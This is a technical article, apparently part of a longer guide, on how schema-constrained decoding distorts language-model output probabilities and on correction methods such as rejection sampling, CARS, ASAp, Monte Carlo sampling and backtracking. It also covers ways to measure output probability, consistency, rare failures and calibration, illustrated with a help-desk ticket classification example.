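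The conditional distribution is not always the better target, however, because it preserves the model's probabilities for exact strings rather than for meanings. Suppose the customer does want a refund, and after "refund" the model puts the other 0.95 on ending the reply. The model's most likely answer is then "refund", which means the same as "refund request" but isn't on the list. Retrying discards all the "refund" replies and returns "fraud" 92% of the time, while masking turns them into "refund request", the correct label.

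### Why masking never lowers the probability of an allowed answer

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a result that seems to contradict the fraud example. Each $Z_t$ is a sum of probabilities, so it is at most 1, and so is the product of all of them. Dividing by a number no greater than 1 can't make a probability smaller, so for every allowed output

$$M(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\prod_t Z_t(y)} \ge P(y)$$

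If $y$ is the correct answer, masking cannot reduce the chance of getting it. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The prompt, the required format and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without the mask.
- The schema allows the correct answer.
- At every step, at least one allowed token has a probability above zero.
- Only an exact match with the correct answer counts, so a right answer in the wrong format is an error.

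The gain is positive if the mask blocks at least one token with positive probability at some step of the correct answer. Otherwise, the two probabilities are equal.

The inequality holds for the fraud message. Masking raises "fraud" from 0.36 to $0.36 / 0.9 = 0.40$ because it blocks replies such as "fraud report", but it raises "refund request" from 0.03 to 0.60. It moves the probability of an invalid reply to allowed replies with the same beginning, so the 0.57 from "refund scam" goes to "refund request", and only the 0.04 from "fraud report" goes to "fraud". The proof compares masking with leaving the model unconstrained and counting every invalid reply as wrong, not with the conditional distribution, which gives "fraud" 0.92.

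Masking also changes the kind of error. Without a constraint, 61% of the replies are invalid, all of which a validator would catch, and only 3% are valid but wrong. With masking, 60% are valid but wrong, and a validator would not catch them. For a help desk that can send invalid replies to a person, masking makes this message harder to handle even though it raises the share of correct labels.

Relaxing the fourth assumption can reverse the result. If a person reading the replies would accept "refund scam" as meaning fraud, the unconstrained model is right 93% of the time, compared with 40% for the masked model.

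The schema may also block correct answers. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a type checker restricted which tokens a model could write next in a TypeScript program. With greedy decoding, StarCoder2 7B solved 56.67% of the problems in the MBPP benchmark without the checker and 52.05% with it. A perfect checker could not have lowered the score, because it would have allowed every token of a correct program, and greedy decoding would have written the same program. The researchers attribute the drop to limitations of the checker.

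The guarantee also does not cover constraints on the reasoning itself. Nguyen and colleagues show that the effect of such constraints is indeterminate, because they may remove good lines of reasoning along with bad ones.

### Rejection sampling

Retrying from scratch until a reply is valid, known as rejection sampling, samples exactly from the conditional distribution. The fraud message needs an average of $1/0.39 \approx 2.6$ attempts. Feeding the validator's error message back to the model changes the prompt and therefore the distribution.

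The number of attempts needed to get a valid output depends on how often the model follows the required format. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for test files for the SQLite database. Only 2 of 500 replies fitted the grammar, which implies about 250 attempts per valid file.

Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, make rejection sampling cheaper by removing known errors from later attempts. Their method, CARS, works like this on the fraud message:

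1. The model writes "refund scam", which is invalid, and CARS discards it.
2. The engine lists every invalid token at each point the reply passed through. After "refund", that is everything except " request".
3. CARS subtracts the probability of those continuations. "Refund" now has 0.03 left and "fraud" still has 0.40, so the next attempt starts with "refund" only 7% of the time.
4. The next attempt is valid with probability $0.39/0.43$, or 91%, compared with 39% for the first.

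The accepted replies still follow the conditional distribution exactly, because CARS discards invalid attempts instead of forcing them into a valid form. CARS needed 183 attempts on average to collect 100 valid molecules written as text, compared with 793 for plain rejection sampling. For one kind of XML test file, CARS needed 440 attempts, while plain rejection sampling had not produced 100 valid files after 2,000.

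CARS is less useful when invalid replies don't share a beginning. If the only rule is that a certain token must appear at position 20, each failure rules out one of a vast number of 19-token beginnings. On one set of SQL test files, no exact method produced 100 valid samples within the limit with the Qwen models.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and improves with each sample. After each output, it records how much probability the mask blocked at each step and uses this to lower its estimate of $c$, which starts at 1. If the first reply to the fraud message is "refund request", its estimate of $c$ after "refund" drops to 0.05, and the share of "refund" falls from 60% to 7%. Unlike rejection sampling, ASAp never produces an invalid output, but its early samples have the same bias as masking.

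ASAp's estimates approach the true values as the number of samples grows, but often slowly. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with Mistral 7B. On two sets of programming problems, ASAp's average probabilities were much closer to the target than masking's, but on six sentence-parsing problems they were slightly further away. In some cases ASAp improved little even after 2,000 samples. The effect on correctness also varied. On one problem, ASAp produced a correct program in 1,588 of 2,000 samples and masking in 12, but on another, ASAp did so in 69 and masking in 363.

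What ASAp and CARS learn applies only to the prompt they learned it from. This suits someone who needs a thousand different test files from the same prompt. A help desk sends each message to the model once, and a new message changes the probabilities, so ASAp would have to start again with each ticket.

### Markov-chain sampling

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from one masked output and revise it repeatedly. At each step, their program cuts the current output at a random point, generates a new ending with the mask, and decides whether to keep the new version. It moves from output $w$ to output $w'$ with probability

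$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(w')\,q(w \mid w')}{P(w)\,q(w' \mid w)}\right)$$

where $q(w' \mid w)$ is the chance of proposing $w'$ from $w$. The total probability of all valid outputs, which is impractical to compute, cancels out of the fraction.

In the simplest version, every proposal is a masked output generated from scratch. For the fraud message, the fraction for a move from "refund request" to "fraud" is $(0.36 \times 0.6)/(0.03 \times 0.4) = 18$, so the program always accepts it. It accepts the reverse move one time in 18. The share of "refund request" falls from 60% to 37% after one step, 11% after five and 8% after ten. Every intermediate output is valid, and each step brings the distribution closer to the conditional one, but ten steps require ten extra generations.

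### Sequential Monte Carlo sampling

Sequential Monte Carlo methods develop many partial outputs at once and reallocate effort among them as they grow. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied the idea to language models at a cost similar to beam search. In its basic form with a mask, each round has three parts:

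1. The decoder adds one masked token to each partial output.
2. The program weights each partial output by $Z_t$, the probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at that step.
3. It draws a new set of partial outputs in proportion to the weights, so that some multiply and others disappear.

Of 100 partial outputs sampled for the fraud message, about 60 start with "refund" and 40 with "fraud". At the next step, each "refund" output has a weight of 0.05 and each "fraud" output a weight of 0.9, so the two groups' total weights are 3 and 36. Redrawing 100 outputs in that proportion gives about 8 that start with "refund" and 92 that start with "fraud".

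The method needs enough copies that some are likely to begin well. With two copies, both start with "refund" 36% of the time, and reweighting cannot then recover "fraud". With ten copies, all ten start with "refund" 0.6% of the time.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of copies needed by improving the proposed tokens. Ordinary masking allows a token if some valid ending exists at any length, so a model can keep opening brackets until it reaches its limit. The paper's engine allows only tokens that can still lead to a valid output within the limit. A second version adds a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model trained to imitate the language model, and calculates exactly how likely that simpler model is to finish with a valid output. In tests on function calls, sentences with required keywords,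 and database queries, the methods reached the target distribution with significantly fewer copies than ordinary masking. They require a schema that a finite-state machine can represent, which excludes unlimited nesting.

### The methods compared on database queries

Parys and colleagues tested several corrections on the same task, using Llama 3.1 8B to translate 1,034 English questions into SQL, the standard database language. A grammar enforced SQL's syntax, and a query counted as correct if it returned the right data.

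| Method | Correct queries | Generations per question |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| Markov chain, 10 steps | 56.9% | 10 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 copies | 56.7% | 10 |

All four corrections beat masking by 4 to 5 points. The differences among them are about the size of the variation between repeated trials, so they can't be ranked by accuracy, but the exact methods that need little compute did as well as the methods that need more. Rejection sampling did well because about half of the model's unconstrained queries fitted the grammar. Its advantage would shrink or disappear with a grammar that the model rarely satisfies.

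### Backtracking

Li and colleagues' decoder, AdapTrack, goes back and changes earlier tokens when they lead to a poor choice. In the PyTorch example, the mask blocks "rank" after "matrix_". AdapTrack then recalculates the probability of the first token, "matrix", which falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. It keeps "matrix" with probability $0.55/60.46$, or about 0.9%, and otherwise picks a different first token, most likely the start of "linalg.matrix_rank".

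For the fraud message, the decoder would write "refund", find that only 0.05 of the next token's probability is allowed, and recalculate the share of "refund" as 0.07. It would keep "refund" with probability $0.07/0.6$, or about 12%, and otherwise switch to "fraud". The decoder does extra computation only when it meets a problem, and nothing has to be learned in advance.

Li and colleagues compared masking with backtracking on 419 functions whose names changed between versions 1 and 2 of the TensorFlow library, a test they designed to provoke the distortion. When the constraint allowed only version 2 names, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B wrote the right one 11.0% of the time with masking and 50.6% with backtracking. On 1,000 files of real code that use such functions, StarCoder2 7B scored 29.8% with masking and 41.4% with backtracking. The gains were smaller on general programming problems. Qwen2.5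 Coder 7B solved 64.2% of the HumanEval benchmark with masking, 69.2% with backtracking and 65.4% with no constraint.

Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) describe a decoder in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that allows some distortion in return for speed. It backtracks only after generating an invalid token, and usually keeps most of the text before that token. They simulated a model that writes three letters, each equally likely to be A, B or C, and banned every string starting with A except AAC. Masking had a divergence of 0.38 from the conditional distribution. Partial backtracking reduced this to 0.15, and a version of ASAp that starts over after each error reduced it to 0.001. The three methods needed similar numbers of model runs per token, at 1.11, 1.21 and 1.23 respectively. When only four of the 27 strings were valid, the gap widened, and they needed 1.67, 2.14 and 3.64.

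### Learning the correction in advance

Özgü and colleagues estimate $c$ before any request arrives. For each grammar, they draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the language model and record whether each one is valid. They then fit a small statistical model to predict validity from the candidate token and the engine's position in the grammar, which the engine already tracks to compute the mask. During generation, the decoder multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the prediction. Fitting takes at most five minutes.

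They tested this on 14 grammars for small logic programs with Mistral 7B. The version based on logistic regression, a simple prediction formula, was at least as close to the conditional distribution as masking on 12 of them, and on average the method's divergence was between a fifth and a quarter of masking's. It took 2.5 seconds per output, against 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp, which the researchers limited to 100 samples per grammar. It was faster than masking, probably because it avoids branches that force long endings. On four database queries the results were mixed, and masking was closest to the conditional distribution on the one query that joined two tables. On the full SQL grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single output.

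These tests measured closeness to the conditional distribution, not whether answers were correct. The prediction also depends on the position in the grammar, not on the prompt's meaning. At the help desk, " request" is likely to follow "refund" when a customer wants money back and unlikely when a customer describes a scam. A correction fitted on a mixture of tickets would probably fall between those two probabilities.

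*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the model itself. During training, the model writes several valid outputs for each input, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them without the mask. One score is the probability of the output given the input, which penalizes valid but unlikely answers such as "refund request". The other is the probability of reconstructing the input from the output, which penalizes vague answers. The training needs no human-written reference answers.

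The researchers tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on translation into written sign-language notation, sorting research papers by subject and finding names in text. The trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than greedy masking, with no extra computation per request. Beam search on the untrained model was better at finding names, scoring 85.7 against 78.7 for the largest model, but took about three times as much generation. With the smallest model, the trained version beat importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo on two of the three tasks, although these used about ten times as much generation. The method is designed to improve answers, not to reproduce the conditional distribution, and the model must be trained again for each new grammar.

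A developer who uses a commercial service can't install most of these methods, but can turn off enforcement and retry from scratch whenever a reply breaks the schema. This samples from the conditional distribution if the service draws each reply independently. The fraud example suggests a cheaper remedy, which none of these studies tested. If the help desk adds "refund scam" to the allowed values and has its software convert that value to "fraud", the mask no longer forces " request" after "refund". With the same model probabilities, 97% of the replies would become "fraud".

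## Measuring the probability of an output

For the ticket about the frozen payment page, the same model at temperature 1 gives "billing" a probability of 0.46, 0.72 or 0.82, depending on what the help desk wants to know.

- 0.46 is the chance that the unconstrained model writes exactly this string, which is how often a plain request returns the label the software expects.
- 0.72 is the chance that the decoder picks "billing" when the mask allows only the three labels, which is how often the software receives "billing" with the schema enforced.
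- 0.82 is the chance that an unconstrained reply means billing, if "payment" and "Billing" count as the same answer.

The last two figures differ mainly because of "payment". Masking divides its probability of 0.30 among the three labels, including "bug" and "account", while software that converts "payment" to "billing" adds all of it to "billing". The chance that "billing" is right also depends on the help desk's rule for filing tickets, so none of the three figures measures it.

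### Adding up token probabilities

The probability of a complete output is the product of its token probabilities, each given the text before it. Services usually report the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, which add instead of multiplying:

$$\ln P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output and $n$ is its length in tokens. Logarithms also help because the product of several hundred token probabilities can be too small for a computer to store.

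For the customer whose app crashed during a payment, the model gave "bug" a probability of 0.40 and then "high" a probability of 0.9. The log-probabilities are −0.916 and −0.105, which add up to about −1.02, so the probability of "bug" followed by "high" is $e^{-1.02}$, or about 0.36. The 0.9 applies only after "bug". Over all categories, "high" has a probability between 0.54 and 0.69, depending on how likely it is after "account". Reading 0.9 as the model's confidence in the priority therefore ignores its uncertainty about the category.

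The sum should include the token that ends the reply. The model started its reply to the message about the emptied card with "fraud" 40% of the time, but it wrote "fraud" and stopped only 36% of the time, because it sometimes went on to write "fraud report".

The same string can also come from different tokens. A model could write "billing" as one token or as "bill" followed by "ing", and the exact probability of the string is the sum over all such splits. The extra splits usually add little, because the tokenizer nearly always splits a word the same way in training text. Different spellings add more. If the software ignores case, "Billing" adds 0.06. For a short label, a developer can list the variants and add up their probabilities, but a sentence has too many possible wordings.

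### Long outputs

An output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a 200-token record with a probability of 0.99 per token has a probability of only 0.13. To compare outputs of different lengths, researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $P^{1/n}$, where $P$ is the output's probability and $n$ is its length in tokens.

Length normalization, which takes the nth root of an n-token output's probability, can hide a single uncertain token. Suppose a date in a 40-token record depends on one token with a probability of 0.3, and the other 39 tokens, mostly brackets and keys, have probabilities of 0.999 each. The whole record has a probability of 0.29, but its length-normalized score is 0.97. It is more useful to score each value in a record separately by multiplying the probabilities of only the tokens that make it up.

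### Before or after the mask

When a service enforces a schema, the log-probability of "billing" could be $\ln 0.46 = -0.78$ or $\ln 0.72 = -0.33$, depending on whether the service records it before or after masking. The service may also calculate the reported value separately from the one its sampler uses. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, claims that OpenAI does this and hides information about special tokens. I have found no confirmation of either claim from OpenAI.

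A developer can check whether the reported probabilities come from before or after the mask by requesting the most likely alternatives to the first output token for an ambiguous ticket. If "payment", which is not one of the three labels, appears with a substantial probability, the values come from before the mask. If only the three labels appear and their probabilities sum to one, the values come from after it. Repeating the request at two temperatures shows whether the values include temperature scaling.

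The interface described in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page returns up to 20 alternative tokens per position. If each label is one token, a developer can read all three probabilities from one unconstrained request and calculate the masked value, $0.46/0.64$. A label missing from the list normally has a lower probability than the last token listed. Longer labels are harder to measure because the service returns no probabilities for text that the model did not write. On a private server, a developer can append each candidate label to the prompt and read its token probabilities.

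### Which models return log-probabilities

Most of the strongest commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, do not return log-probabilities. Goh and Mueller (2026) name Anthropic's models among those that don't in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*. Goh and Mueller could score outputs by token probability for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5, but not for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. J_Kvt reported the same gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities, and that this is intended.

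Support for token probabilities is less clear in OpenAI's models between GPT-5 and GPT-6. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4. All four returned the probability of the token they wrote, but all except GPT-5.1 gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. The example requests switched reasoning off. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

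Enforcing a schema can also remove the log-probabilities. *GPT-5.1/5.2* is a post by a developer who wanted to use them to measure confidence in classification labels. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned them for ordinary replies but returned an empty list when a JSON schema was enforced. A reply in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, posted after an investigation, explains that the field is optional and may be empty even when a developer requests it. Software that depends on these values should check that they are present.

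Open-weight models give the most access to token probabilities. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) takes them directly from the serving program vLLM. Fu and colleagues found that even with this access, the values vary slightly from run to run.

### Answers that follow reasoning

If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the label depends on the reasoning it happened to write. The overall probability of an answer $a$ is an average over all possible reasoning texts $r$:

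$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose that 70% of the reasoning texts for a ticket conclude that the problem is a money dispute, after which the model writes "billing" with probability 0.99. The other 30% blame the payment page, after which it writes "billing" with probability 0.01. The overall probability of "billing" is $0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 \approx 0.70$. A developer who reads the log-probability after a single run will see the equivalent of 0.99 for whichever label came out.

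There are too many possible reasoning texts to sum over, so the probability of "billing" is estimated by sampling many texts and averaging the label's probability after each. In this example, 20 texts give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. This is only slightly better than counting the labels, because the label is almost certain once the reasoning is written. Averaging probabilities helps more when the label is still uncertain after the reasoning.

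Multiplying the token probabilities of the whole reply, including its reasoning, gives the probability of that exact wording. It does not give the probability of the label, because replies with different wording can support the same label equally well.

### Counting repeated runs

When a service returns no probabilities, the developer can run the request $n$ times and count. If the true probability is $p$, the observed share falls within this margin of it about 95% of the time:

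$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With the mask, "billing" has a probability of 0.72. For 100 runs, the 95% margin of error is $1.96 \times \sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28 / 100} = 0.088$, or about 9 percentage points, so an observed share of 0.65 or 0.79 would be within the expected range. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

The formula works badly for rare failures, because a test that finds none gives a margin of zero. The usual solution is to find the highest failure rate $f$ that would produce no failures 5% of the time. Solving $(1-f)^n = 0.05$ gives an $f$ of about $3/n$.

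| Runs | Margin at a probability of 0.72 | Upper bound on the failure rate if no run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 points | 11% |
| 100 | 9 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.9 points | 0.03% |

A test of 1,000 runs with no failures is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. At 10,000 tickets a day, a failure rate of 0.3% means 30 failures a day. With the firmest earlier prompt, the probability of an invalid label was about 0.0014, so 1,000 runs would include no invalid labels about a quarter of the time.

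Running one ticket 1,000 times estimates the failure rate for that ticket only. To estimate the rate across all customers, the help desk needs to run 1,000 different tickets, drawn at random, once each. It also has to prevent the service from returning stored replies, since these are copies of earlier outputs.

Published tests often use ten runs per question, which provide little evidence of high consistency. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, count a model as sure of its answer if at least 9 of 10 runs agree, and treat this as equivalent to 99% consistency. By my calculation, an answer with a probability of 0.9 passes that test 74% of the time.

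When runs are limited, it makes sense to use more of them on the doubtful requests. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses a few initial runs and similarities between prompts to rank the prompts that have not yet failed. This finds more hidden failures, but because the method favors risky prompts, the failure rate in its sample does not estimate the overall rate.

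### Consistency scores for records

Exact matching is too strict for many records. Two runs may produce the same invoice with its keys in a different order, or describe the same fault as "page froze" and "page stopped responding". Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, propose a similarity score for JSON records, STED, which works in four steps:

1. It turns each record into a tree, with objects and lists as branches and values as leaves.
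2. It compares keys and text values by meaning, using vectors from an embedding model, and compares numbers exactly.
3. At each level, it finds the pairing of branches with the lowest total difference, so order does not matter.
4. It divides the total difference, plus a small penalty for unmatched branches, by the number of branches in the larger record, and subtracts the result from 1.

To get a consistency score for repeated runs, the method takes the standard deviation of the similarities, divides it by the largest possible value to get $\hat\sigma$, and computes

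$$\text{consistency} = \left(\frac{1}{1+2\hat\sigma}\right)^{20}$$

This formula is so steep that a spread of only 5% of the maximum gives a score of 0.15. A more serious flaw is that it measures how much the similarities vary, not how high they are. If ten records all differ from one another by the same amount, the spread is zero and the score is a perfect 1. The average similarity over all pairs, which Wang and colleagues also define, avoids this problem.

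One test ran six models on 75 JSON tasks, ten times at each of nine temperatures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, though its score fell from 0.717 at a temperature of 0.1 to 0.581 at 0.9. Its structure hardly varied, scoring 1.000 at every temperature up to 0.8, while its content scored between 0.41 and 0.57. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell further, from 0.674 to 0.428. A lower temperature did not always help, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.595 at 0.1 and 0.666 at 0.2. All of these models are now old.

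STED can also give high scores to outputs with errors that break software. Renaming every key to an equivalent, such as "userName" for "user_name", still gave a similarity of 0.856, although a program looking for the original key would find nothing. Changes that altered the meaning of values scored 0.954 on average and harmless rewording scored 0.981, so the score barely separates a wrong value from a paraphrase. Schema enforcement prevents renamed keys but can still let wrong values through.

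*Object Aligner* (2026), a competing scorer, points out that STED ignores list order everywhere and has no settings for individual fields. Order can matter, as in a list of repair steps. Object Aligner lets the schema declare which lists are ordered, and its scores are repeatable because it needs no embedding model. For the help desk, it would be simpler still to compute a separate agreement rate for each field, using exact matching for the category and priority and comparing meaning only for free text.

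### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely a model's probability is spread over different answers:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as the theoretical starting point for methods that judge uncertainty by sampling. The entropy for the ticket's five possible labels is 1.29, compared with 1.61 if all five were equally likely.

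Semantic entropy applies the same formula to meanings. The developer samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and adds up the probability of each group. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect made-up answers. On the ticket, "billing", "payment" and "Billing" form one group with probability 0.82, and the other two groups have 0.14 and 0.04. The semantic entropy is 0.57, less than half the figure for exact strings, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about wording.

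The semantic entropy depends on how the software groups the answers. If it puts "payment" in its own group, the entropy rises to 1.11. For free text, another model usually decides which answers match, and it can make mistakes too. With the schema enforced, every label is its own group and the entropy is 0.74. This is higher than 0.57 because masking moved part of the probability of "payment" to "bug" and "account".

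### Estimating rare outputs

Failures too rare to appear in a test can still occur daily in a large service. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure could happen thousands of times daily. A developer may need around a million runs to estimate a probability of about $10^{-5}$ by counting failures.

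In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often greedy decoding produces a particular token when the input is random. They used small models with 1, 2 and 4 layers, and tokens whose true probabilities lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model runs.

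Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that produces the rare token more often and corrects for the change. If an input has probability $p(x)$ in normal use and $q(x)$ in the altered distribution, each occurrence counts as $p(x)/q(x)$. For example, suppose one ticket in 100,000 is of a kind that always causes a failure. If a tenth of the tickets in a test set are of this kind, the test will produce plenty of failures, and each one counts as 0.0001 of a failure.

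The second approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability without finding an input that triggers the token. One version takes the model's activations for many inputs and splits each into a part that favors the rare token and a remainder. It then combines each part that favors the token with every remainder, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion artificial cases. This assumes the two parts are independent. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

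Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often fails to find any triggering input and returns an estimate of zero, while the recombining method tends to overestimate. Their method replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million chance is six one-in-ten chances in a row. It was more accurate than recombining on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and about equal on the 2-layer one. Recombining could do better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate. The best method therefore depends on whether a missed failure is worse than a false alarm.

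Liu and colleagues describe a method for estimating the probability of a failure on a single fixed prompt with random sampling, using samples only from the original model. Suppose it starts 1,000 replies, each with a weight of 0.001, and pauses after a few tokens. It sorts the partial replies into groups and finds that 10 look likely to end in a failure. It copies these until there are 500, each with a weight of 0.00002, and cuts the other 990 down to 500, each with a weight of 0.00198. Each group's total weight stays the same. If 50 of the copied replies end in failure and no others do, the estimate is $50 \times 0.00002 = 0.001$. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the replies are grouped, so poor grouping only makes it noisier. They use the model's internal values to form the groups, so the method can't be used with most commercial services.

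Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely the worst request is to produce an unwanted output when there are many more requests than anyone has tested. Each request has its own probability $p$ of producing that output, and most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest $p$. They found that each time the number of requests grows tenfold, $-\ln p$ for the worst request shrinks by a roughly constant factor. For example, if the worst of 100 tickets has a 0.01% chance of an invalid label and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance, $-\ln p$ has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor twice more gives 0.56% for the worst of 10,000 tickets and 2.1% for the worst of 100,000.

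In their tests, which mostly concerned instructions for making dangerous substances, they fitted this pattern to the ten highest values among 100 to 1,000 requests and used it to forecast the highest value among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some of the misses were large. The method also assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, which would not hold if a product launch brought in new kinds of ticket.

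### Whether a probable answer is right

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 tickets labelled with a confidence of 0.9, about 90 should have the correct label. Expected calibration error measures this by sorting answers into bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It measures only ranking, so a model that is always too confident can still have a good AUROC.

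Consistent answers are often wrong, as Pinhanez and colleagues found when they asked models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge ten times each:

| Model | Temperature | Questions with at least 9 matching answers | Share of those answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 86% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.3 | 99% | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0 | 98% | 71% |
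| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.3 | 96% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.0 | 87% | 88% |

Mixtral gave nearly the same answers every time, and 29% of them were wrong. For the other two models, agreement at temperature 1 was better evidence that an answer was correct than agreement at 0.3. Lowering the temperature makes a weak preference look firm without giving the model any more information. For example, a temperature of 0.2 raised the probability of "billing" from 0.46 to 0.89. A developer who uses agreement between runs to measure confidence should therefore keep the temperature near 1.

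### Computed, sampled and self-reported confidence

A developer can get a confidence figure from token probabilities, from agreement between runs, or by asking the model for one, for example with a "confidence" field in the schema. Any of the three can be well calibrated while another is not, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

Self-reported confidence is least reliable for small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, whether or not they are right. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* cites earlier work in which the stated confidence of models trained with reinforcement learning usually performed worse than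 their token probabilities. *Position* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make overconfidence worse.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that training a model to follow human preferences may damage the calibration of its token probabilities, and that asking such a model for a score or a ranked list of guesses can work better. Goh and Mueller, of the data-quality company Cleanlab, tested the average log-probability for finding errors in JSON records. Its success varied widely between models, as we would expect if brackets and keys dilute the average.

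CONSTRUCT sends each record to a second model in five separate requests, some of which score the whole record and some the individual fields, and combines the scores. In one example, the source gave an invoice date of February 12, 2024 and a total of $1,530.00, but the record had "2024-02-31" and "1530.50". The method scored these fields 0.03 and 0.16, and the two correct fields 0.99 and 0.98. It found errors better than token probabilities or a single checking request on all four datasets and for all five models, though the same researchers built both the method and the benchmark. It ran on GPT-4.1-mini and needs no log-probabilities, so it also works for models that don't provide them.

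Confidence in a single field can be much higher than confidence in the whole record. On a dataset with 56 kinds of personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right but only 46% of the records entirely right. If the errors were independent, only about 30% of the records would have been entirely right, so the errors tend to occur in the same records.

Comparisons between the three kinds of confidence give conflicting results, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) offers a reason. The ranking of token and self-reported confidence can change with how researchers measure them, even on the same answers. Calibration also tends to be worse on unfamiliar material. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), confidence scores from repeated runs had a calibration error of 17.6 points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on others.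 Extra training on confidence reduced these errors to 9.7 and 18.2, which are still large.

It makes sense for the help desk to measure calibration on its own tickets. It can sort several hundred tickets with known labels into bands by the model's confidence, then use the share of correct labels in each band in place of that confidence. If a band has 50 tickets and 80% are labeled correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way, so a few wide bands are better than many narrow ones.

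### First tokens and written answers

Many multiple-choice tests take the model's answer to be whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" has the highest probability at the first position of the reply. This works only if the model would answer with a bare letter. A chat model may start with "The" or "My answer is", or decline to answer, and the most probable letter at the first position may not be the one it eventually writes.

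*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the written answers of chat models and found that the two matched poorly. The probabilities were also more sensitive to the format of the prompt and more biased towards particular options than the written answers were. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers generally scored better than first-token ones on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Newer models may follow an instruction to answer with a single letter more reliably than the models in these studies.

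The same problem can affect the ticket. If a model would naturally write "The customer was charged twice, so this is billing", the probabilities of the three labels at the first position do not describe that answer. A mask that allows only the labels makes the decoder choose from those probabilities. The 0.72 then accurately measures what the software will receive, but not what the model would have answered in a sentence. The help desk can check whether the two differ by running a sample of tickets with and without the mask and counting how often the labels match.

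## Whether format requirements and constraints lower accuracy

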